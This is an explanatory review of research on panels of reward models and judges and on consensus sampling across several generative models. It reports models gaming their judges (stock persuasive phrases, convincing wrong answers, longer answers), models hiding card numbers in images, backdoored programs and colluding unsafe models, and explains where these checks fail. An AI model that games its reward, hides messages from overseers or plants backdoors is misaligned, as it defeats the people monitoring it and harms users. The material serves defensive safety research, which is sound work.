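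Two checks that qualify are hard to find. If both also overrate long answers, the estimate leaves out that error. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing checks that work differently, such as an exact comparison with a known answer and a held-out judge. When they compared two held-out reward models from different families, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the models must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

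### Tests with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab then had panels of reward models choose among 32 answers from two small language models, and measured quality with a held-out reward model. Increasing the panel from one reward model to four cut the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The choices improved less, with the gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best one available falling from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, though Afrin and Shihab's own argument implies that relying on a single noisy check makes this estimate too low.

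A second test used the maths problems of GSM8K, where the right answers are known. The language model was tiny and solved only about 3% of problems per attempt. Choosing among 32 sampled answers by the average score of five judges found a right answer for 10.0% of the 120 test problems, although 36.7% of the problems had at least one right answer in the sample. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate rules for combining scores was reliably better than the plain average, and the best of them solved only one more problem.

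The mathematics also gives little practical assurance so far. Afrin and Shihab derived a version of the limit that doesn't assume bell-shaped errors, and estimated it from 80 pairs of answers. The estimate was too loose to be useful in all 855 settings they tried, and they calculate that a useful estimate would need about 100,000 pairs. The limit also assumes that the distribution of the judges' errors stays the same during the search, but training can easily change it.

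### Averages, worst cases and penalties

Afrin and Shihab's analysis helps explain two earlier studies that seemed to disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining judges' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance between judges. This invented example shows what the rules can and can't do.

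| Answer | Five judges' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − ½ × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Poor, one judge overrates it | 12, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 7.2 | 6 | 4.3 |
| Poor, all judges overrate it | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

With the mean, one judge's large error can make a bad answer outscore the good one. The two cautious rules prevent this, but they work by reacting to disagreement among the judges, so neither helps in the last row.

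Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained five smaller reward models on its preferences, using the same data but different random seeds, and searched through up to 12,500 answers per prompt. To imitate careless human labels, they flipped a quarter of the preferences. With the flipped labels, choosing answers by the mean score eventually gave worse results as the search grew, while the cautious rules did not have this problem. By the end of the search, all three rules did up to 75% better than a single reward model.

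Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt the results. A panel of four or five reward models was enough to get most of the benefit.

This set-up favoured ensembles. The model used as the ground truth also supplied the labels, and Coste and colleagues added only random errors. Human preferences also contain systematic biases, such as a liking for longer answers, which every reward model in an ensemble can learn.

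Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, which used real human preferences for two of its three tasks. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, giving 25 reward models per task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

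Those differences improved the ensembles. A larger evaluation model rated the chosen summary higher than the original model's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with five that differed in pretraining. But fine-tuning several copies of one model is cheaper than pretraining several models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that organisations typically train only one reward model per domain because of the cost.

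Even the more varied ensembles of reward models kept their shared errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids getting them wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this happens because training moves the model's answers far from anything in the preference data, where the reward models all extrapolate in the same way.

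The later *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on the average of n reward models approaches the result of training on a perfect reward at a rate of 1/√n, provided the models' errors average to zero for every answer. That assumption rules out shared error, and the paper leaves systematic bias to future work, so the result doesn't contradict Eisenstein and colleagues' findings.

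### Training against several judges

Rentschler and Roberts found the same failure with language models as judges in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). They trained a small model on maths problems by asking judges whether each answer was correct. Accuracy at first rose almost as fast as it did in training with known answers, but with longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

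Averaging four judges made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the right answer on 10% of prompts prevented it, and 1% was nearly enough.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a stricter panel, which accepted an answer only if judges from three model families all accepted it. The model under training judged its own answers to school maths problems and was trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, even though it was not used in training. The 55% figure was the lowest of three runs, which averaged 65%.

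When Zhou used the panel's approval as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For a larger judge that was not used in training, the share rose from 56% to 85%. A held-out judge is a weak check if it evaluates answers the same way as the panel.

Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from writing out its reasoning. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was 84%, and the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 points. A model that is nearly always right has few wrong answers to make convincing, so the danger is greatest on tasks the model can barely do.

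The judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, versus 72% when a prompt told it to recompute the answer. A judge that commits to its own answer first accepts a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake itself. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and answers that can be compared exactly. On programming tasks, it made the weakest judge slightly worse.

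Shared errors can also suppress good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with judges' verdicts as the reward. Strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The model had correctly answered only 12 questions of this kind among the 750 used in training, and a majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of those answers. After training, on questions outside the training set, the two models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. This loss was not visible in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate.

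### When more search makes answers worse

An overstated score is harmless if the chosen answers keep improving. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out when they stop improving. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, more search never lowers the expected quality. If large errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, the expected quality levels off but stays above that of a random answer. If very large errors are more common still, as in a Pareto distribution, the highest scores eventually come from errors alone, and the chosen answer is no better than a random one. It can be worse than random if the errors are largest on bad answers.

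Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but contains a trick that earns top marks from every judge. The chance of finding at least one such answer among 4 is 0.4%, so a test at that size would rarely detect one. The chance rises to about 10% among 100 answers and 63% among 1,000. No rule for combining the scores helps, because all the judges give these answers top marks.

In practice, Gui and colleagues rarely saw quality fall. They examined 65 combinations of task and reward model with 32 answers per prompt, and the failures they found were all in code generation. On maths problems with 256 answers each, quality did not reliably fall with any reward model that could see the question. Zhou's selection test on code was more worrying. Going from 1 answer to 16 raised the true success rate only from 27% to 29%, but widened the gap between the judge's approval rate and the true success rate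 from 20 to 59 percentage points.

### Using a panel's scores safely

Developers should use a measurement to set K, the number of answers the panel chooses from. They can draw perhaps 64 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, score them all with the panel, and grade them all with an outside check. This pool gives the expected outside grade of the panel's top choice for every K up to 64. Developers should choose the K at which that grade stops rising, and shouldn't assume that the trend continues beyond 64. A judge's average accuracy can't replace this test, because at K = 64 about half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of scores.

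Sampling an answer at random, with higher probability for higher scores, also softens the search. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this kind of hedging clearly improves on plain best-of-K. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports only a modest benefit for robot-control models, and no single setting that was best for both safety and task success. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty and the length of training control the strength of optimisation, as K does in best-of-K.

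The plain mean is a reasonable first way to combine the scores, once all the judges are on the same scale. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement is worth trying if the labels were noisy or if single judges sometimes make very large errors. Judges with different pretraining are more useful than judges that share pretraining and differ only in fine-tuning.

The outside check matters more than the rule. It should work differently from the judges, using known answers, program tests, or people who haven't seen the scores. Where only models are available, stronger ones from other families are better than nothing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the unanimous verdict of three leading models as such a check, but treats it as a stronger reference and not as the truth. The check should be kept out of the reward, and the final measurement should use fresh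 questions, because choosing among many versions by the same check also optimises against it.

It then helps to follow the score and the check together throughout training, and to break the check down by kind of question, since an average would have missed the lost capitals. If the score keeps rising while the check stays flat, that is a reason to stop and read the highest-scoring answers. In Rentschler and Roberts's runs, the stock phrases were obvious to anyone who looked, but Zhou's convincing wrong answers were short and tidy, and only checking the arithmetic exposed them.

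## Releasing only what several models could have produced

An outside check on a panel of judges works only if it can detect bad answers, and some bad answers look exactly like good ones. A model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture, a technique called steganography, or write a long program with a deliberate security hole. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, cite proofs that inspecting the output cannot reliably expose some of these harms, however capable the inspector. They propose consensus sampling, which combines several models' distributions without judging an answer's content and may refuse to answer.

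The models' probabilities can reveal a hidden message that isn't visible in the output. An ordinary model asked for a picture of a horse spreads its probability over a vast number of acceptable pictures. A model that hides a particular card number in its picture must choose from the few pictures that encode that number, so it gives those pictures a far higher probability than ordinary models do.

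### The algorithm

The user picks k models, how many of them, s, to assume are safe (without saying which), and a maximum number of attempts, R.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a complete answer.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer.
3. Release the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
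4. Otherwise discard the answer and go back to step 1. After R failures, abstain.

With k = 3 and s = 2, if the three models give an answer probabilities of 0.010, 0.012 and 0.009, the two smallest average 0.0095 and all three average 0.0103, so the algorithm releases the answer about 92% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.000001 and 0.000001, the two smallest average 0.000001 and all three average 0.067, so the algorithm releases the answer about 0.0015% of the time.

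When s = k, the ratio is always 1, so the method samples from a linear pool with equal weights. A smaller s makes the method stricter.

### Why the risk is limited

In each attempt, the chance of drawing a given answer is the average of the k models' probabilities for it. Multiplying by the release probability in step 3 cancels that average, so the chance of drawing and releasing the answer is the average of its s smallest probabilities. Over at most R attempts, the chance of releasing it is at most R times that.

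Now add this up over all unsafe answers. For each answer, the average of the s smallest probabilities is no greater than the average over any fixed group of s models. If we choose the s safest models as that group, we get

chance of an unsafe answer ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

The proof doesn't use a definition of "unsafe", and it assumes nothing about the other k − s models. If the two safest of three models each plant a security hole once in a million programs, then with R = 10 the combination releases such a program at most once in 100,000 requests, even if the third model plants one every time.

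By the same reasoning, the algorithm limits how much information unsafe models can smuggle out. Kalai and colleagues show that it behaves as if the safe models had written R drafts and the unsafe models could only influence which draft, if any, is released. This choice among R + 1 options conveys at most log₂(R+1) bits, or 2 bits for R = 3.

### How often it abstains

Let Z be the average of the s smallest probabilities, added up over all possible answers. Each attempt succeeds with probability Z, so

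chance of abstaining = (1 − Z)^R

Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities, so it is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never give the same answer. With three models of which two are safe, the second-smallest probability for any answer is at least the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities. Z is therefore at least half their overlap, whatever probabilities the third model assigns. If the safe models overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R, or 35% for R = 10.

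Allowing more attempts reduces abstention but weakens the guarantee in proportion to the number of attempts. If Z is 0.3, ten attempts reduce abstention to 3%. If Z is 0.001, a thousand attempts still leave it at 37%, and the limit on risk is then a thousand times the safe models' own risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for given models, no other rule can abstain less often without a weaker worst-case guarantee.

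Before relying on the method, a user can estimate Z by sampling answers to typical prompts, scoring them with every model, and averaging the release probabilities.

### Compared with pools that always answer

Log pools and the minimum rule also let each model block an output, but they rescale the remaining probabilities and always produce an answer. In an invented example, three models can each write one of two clean programs or a program with a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker. Models 1 and 2 are safe and each give the backdoored program a probability of 0.001.

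In the first case, models 1 and 2 give the three programs probabilities of (0.500, 0.499, 0.001) and (0.400, 0.599, 0.001), and model 3 gives them (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). In the second case, model 3 instead gives each clean program a probability of one in a billion. In the third, each model gives a different program a probability of 0.998 and each of the other two 0.001. The table shows the chance of releasing the backdoored program, with equal weights for the pools and s = 2 and R = 3 for consensus sampling.

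| | Safe models overlap | Model 3 nearly excludes the clean programs | Safe models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 27% | 33% | 33% |
| Log pool, weights ⅓ | 1.6% | 89% | 33% |
| Minimum rule | 0.5% | over 99.9% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Chance that consensus sampling abstains | 9% | 17% | 99% |

The log pool works well in the first case. In the second, the unsafe model vetoes the clean programs by giving them very low probabilities, which leaves the backdoored program as the most likely. Consensus sampling with s = 2 resists this because a single very low probability only halves a clean program's chance. With s = 1, the limit on risk would still hold, but one hostile model could make the system abstain on every request.

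Because the guarantee counts every refusal as safe, it can hold even when many of the answers are backdoored. In the third column, the algorithm releases the backdoored program in only 0.3% of requests, but it answers just 0.9% of them, so a third of its answers are backdoored.

The log pool's veto is also weaker when the other models give an answer an ordinary probability rather than one near zero. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) works this out for two models that start from the same base model. If training makes an answer 100 times as likely in one model and leaves it unchanged in the other, the linear pool makes it about 50 times as likely as before, and the log pool makes it at least 10 times as likely. The minimum rule leaves its probability unchanged before rescaling.

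### The origin in copyright

The method extends one that *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) introduced to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. The earlier method splits the data into two parts so that each work appears in only one, and trains a model on each part. For any work, one of the two models was not trained on it and could reproduce it only by accident. The method combines the two models with the minimum rule or an equal-weight log pool.

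Suppose each model recites a different memorised poem half the time, and otherwise the two write identically. Each model assigns the other's poem zero probability, so both rules remove the poems and keep everything else. In general, Vyas and colleagues prove that the minimum rule's probability of reproducing a work is at most the probability under the model not trained on it, divided by the overlap between the two models. With an overlap of one half, the minimum rule is therefore at most twice as likely to reproduce the work as that model is to produce it by accident.

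They tested this token by token on two language models of 350 million parameters each. Average log loss on ordinary text fell slightly, from 3.20 to 3.16 with the minimum and to 3.13 with the log pool, so protection did not worsen prediction by this measure.

Another version samples from a model trained on all the data and rejects any output that is more than 2^k times as likely under this model as under either of the other two. Vyas and colleagues tried it on an image generator after adding many copies of two pictures to its training set. With k = 500, the method kept 96.5% of the generated images, and none of 2,000 samples copied either picture. A factor as large as 2^500 can still protect against copying because they estimate that an unexposed model would produce one exact image with a probability of about 2^−7680.

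Rescaling is a weakness here too. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) constructs a training method for which the minimum rule reproduces a work word for word when the prompt merely describes its ideas. The model trained on the work always outputs it in response to that prompt. The work is then the only text that both models could produce, so rescaling raises its probability to 100%, however small it was. Consensus sampling would almost always abstain here. Cohen built the training method to make a mathematical point, and says that the protection may still be useful in many natural settings.

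### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested consensus sampling on random strings of 64 bits. One safe source produced ones and zeros with equal probability, and the other produced ones 52% of the time. An unsafe source fixed between 1 and 16 of the bits to encode a secret. It could still hide a one-bit secret about as well as without consensus sampling, since half of all random strings contain that bit anyway. The algorithm suppressed longer secrets more strongly. For 16 bits and R = 5, the guarantee limits the chance of releasing the secret to about 1 in 9,000.

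The safe sources overlap by about 87%, so this is an easy test. The formula implies that the algorithm abstains at most about 56% of the time with one attempt and 6% with five.

The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as tokens. Two sources used the model normally, and the third used it to hide a fictitious 20-digit card number in each image. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the third source's images. The table shows the results for 30 prompts with s = 2.

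| | Abstained | Released a picture with the number |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| R = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. The set-up also favoured the method, because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. The unsafe source gave its own picture a probability of 1, which made it as conspicuous as possible. Under these conditions Z is one half, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The results fit these predictions, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how well the method would work with models from different developers.

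### Faults in too many models

The algorithm is likely to release an answer if more than k − s models give it a substantial probability. With k = 3 and s = 2, if two models are equally likely to give a bad answer and the third almost never gives it, the algorithm still releases that answer 75% of the time when it is sampled. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. The same jailbreak often works on many models. Ordinary mistakes are also a problem because models often share them.

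To measure the effect of a shared fault, Narang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on either good or bad medical advice and combined them four at a time. The copies trained on bad advice gave harmful answers about half the time. The table shows the number of harmful answers out of 80 for two rules that combine the models token by token and always answer. One rule scores each token by its third-highest probability among the four models, so three models have to support it, and the other by its lowest.

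| Models trained on bad advice | Three must support a token | All four must support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 of 4 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 of 4 | 36 | 13 |

Once three models had the fault, requiring support from three gave no protection. The minimum rule did better but still let harmful advice through, even though at least one model had learned good advice.

### Long answers and unusual ones

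Narang and colleagues also ran consensus sampling on the same groups, with s = 1 and up to 20 attempts. It gave no harmful medical advice, but it answered only one or two of the 80 medical questions. On a task with short, structured answers, it answered 321 to 326 of 360 requests. All the models were versions of one original model, so models from different developers might overlap even less.

Length is the main reason for the difference. Two models that differ slightly at each token can assign very different probabilities to a text of several hundred tokens. A single consistent difference in wording can have the same effect. When one model began every answer with "Eagle:" and another with "Topaz:", consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, although the rest of each answer was unobjectionable.

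Setting s = 3 on the group with one badly trained model raised the number of medical answers from 2 to 78, one of which was harmful. That setting relies on three of the four models being safe. This was true of this group, but a user would normally not know that.

When there are few possible answers, overlap is less of a problem, and a vote can serve the same purpose without using probabilities. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports results for a panel of four models from different families that answers only when all four agree. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the panel answered 85% of the questions and got 99.5% of those right, compared with 95.6% when it answered every question. But its unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, because the models made the same errors.

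Refusing unusual answers can also mean rejecting good ones. The answer with probabilities of 0.2, 0.000001 and 0.000001 could be a planted flaw or a correct proof that only one of the models can find, and the algorithm rejects it either way. Kalai and colleagues accept this because a model that looks uniquely brilliant may also be the malicious one. But the method therefore loses much of the benefit of including a model that is better than the rest.

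### Repeated requests

The guarantee covers one request at a time. Over n requests, the limit on the chance of at least one unsafe answer can be up to n times as large, and leaked information also adds up. The card number in the image experiment takes 67 bits to encode. At 2 bits per answer, an unsafe model would need at least 34 answers to reveal it, which is not many for a system in daily use.

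Cohen proves that a model can meet the copyright method's formal standard on every prompt, with an arbitrarily small leak per answer, and a user can still reconstruct its entire training set by asking enough questions.

### Abstaining less often

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant called reliable consensus sampling, which never abstains. If all R attempts fail, it shortlists the rejected answers with the highest release probabilities, up to s of them. For each one, it adds up the n − s largest probabilities assigned by the n models, then returns the answer with the highest sum.

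The limit on risk gains a second term:

R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × risk of the fallback

The second term is small only when the original algorithm would rarely have abstained. When the models hardly overlap, (1 − Z)^R is close to 1, and the total risk can be almost as high as the fallback's, which has no useful upper limit. The last step can also select the wrong answer. Suppose R = 2 and the algorithm has rejected the two answers from the worked example. Both make the shortlist, and the variant returns the one that has a probability of 0.2 under a single model, as a planted answer would.

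The paper reports an average "safe rate", the share of requests whose final answer came from a safe model, of 77%, compared with 13% for the original. Every refusal by the original lowers its safe rate. Subtracting both the safe rate and the refusal rate from 100% gives the share of requests whose answer came from an unsafe model.

| | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
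| Fewer than half the models unsafe, original | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Fewer than half unsafe, variant | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude, original | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Unsafe models collude, variant | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The variant answers every request, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models. But the share of requests answered by an unsafe model roughly doubles. These results come from simulations with artificially altered probabilities, and the paper didn't check whether the answers were harmful.

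Kalai and colleagues suggest two ways to abstain less often. One is to multiply the release probability by 2^L, capped at 1, which raises the limit on risk by the same factor. The other is to increase the overlap between models, for instance by having several large models each give a short hint to the same small, trusted model, which then writes the answer.

Where a firm guarantee isn't needed, combining models token by token can drop a disputed phrase and keep the rest of the answer. With the "Eagle:" and "Topaz:" models, Narang and colleagues found that the minimum rule removed the openings from all 320 answers. In 305 of them, it kept a closing joke that both models had learned to add. For the medical models, they also tried a rule that keeps a change from the original model only if all four fine-tuned models changed in the same direction. It gave 3 or 4 harmful answers out of 80 in every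 group, even with three badly trained models. This rule falls back on the original model whenever the fine-tuned models disagree, so it is only as safe as the original.
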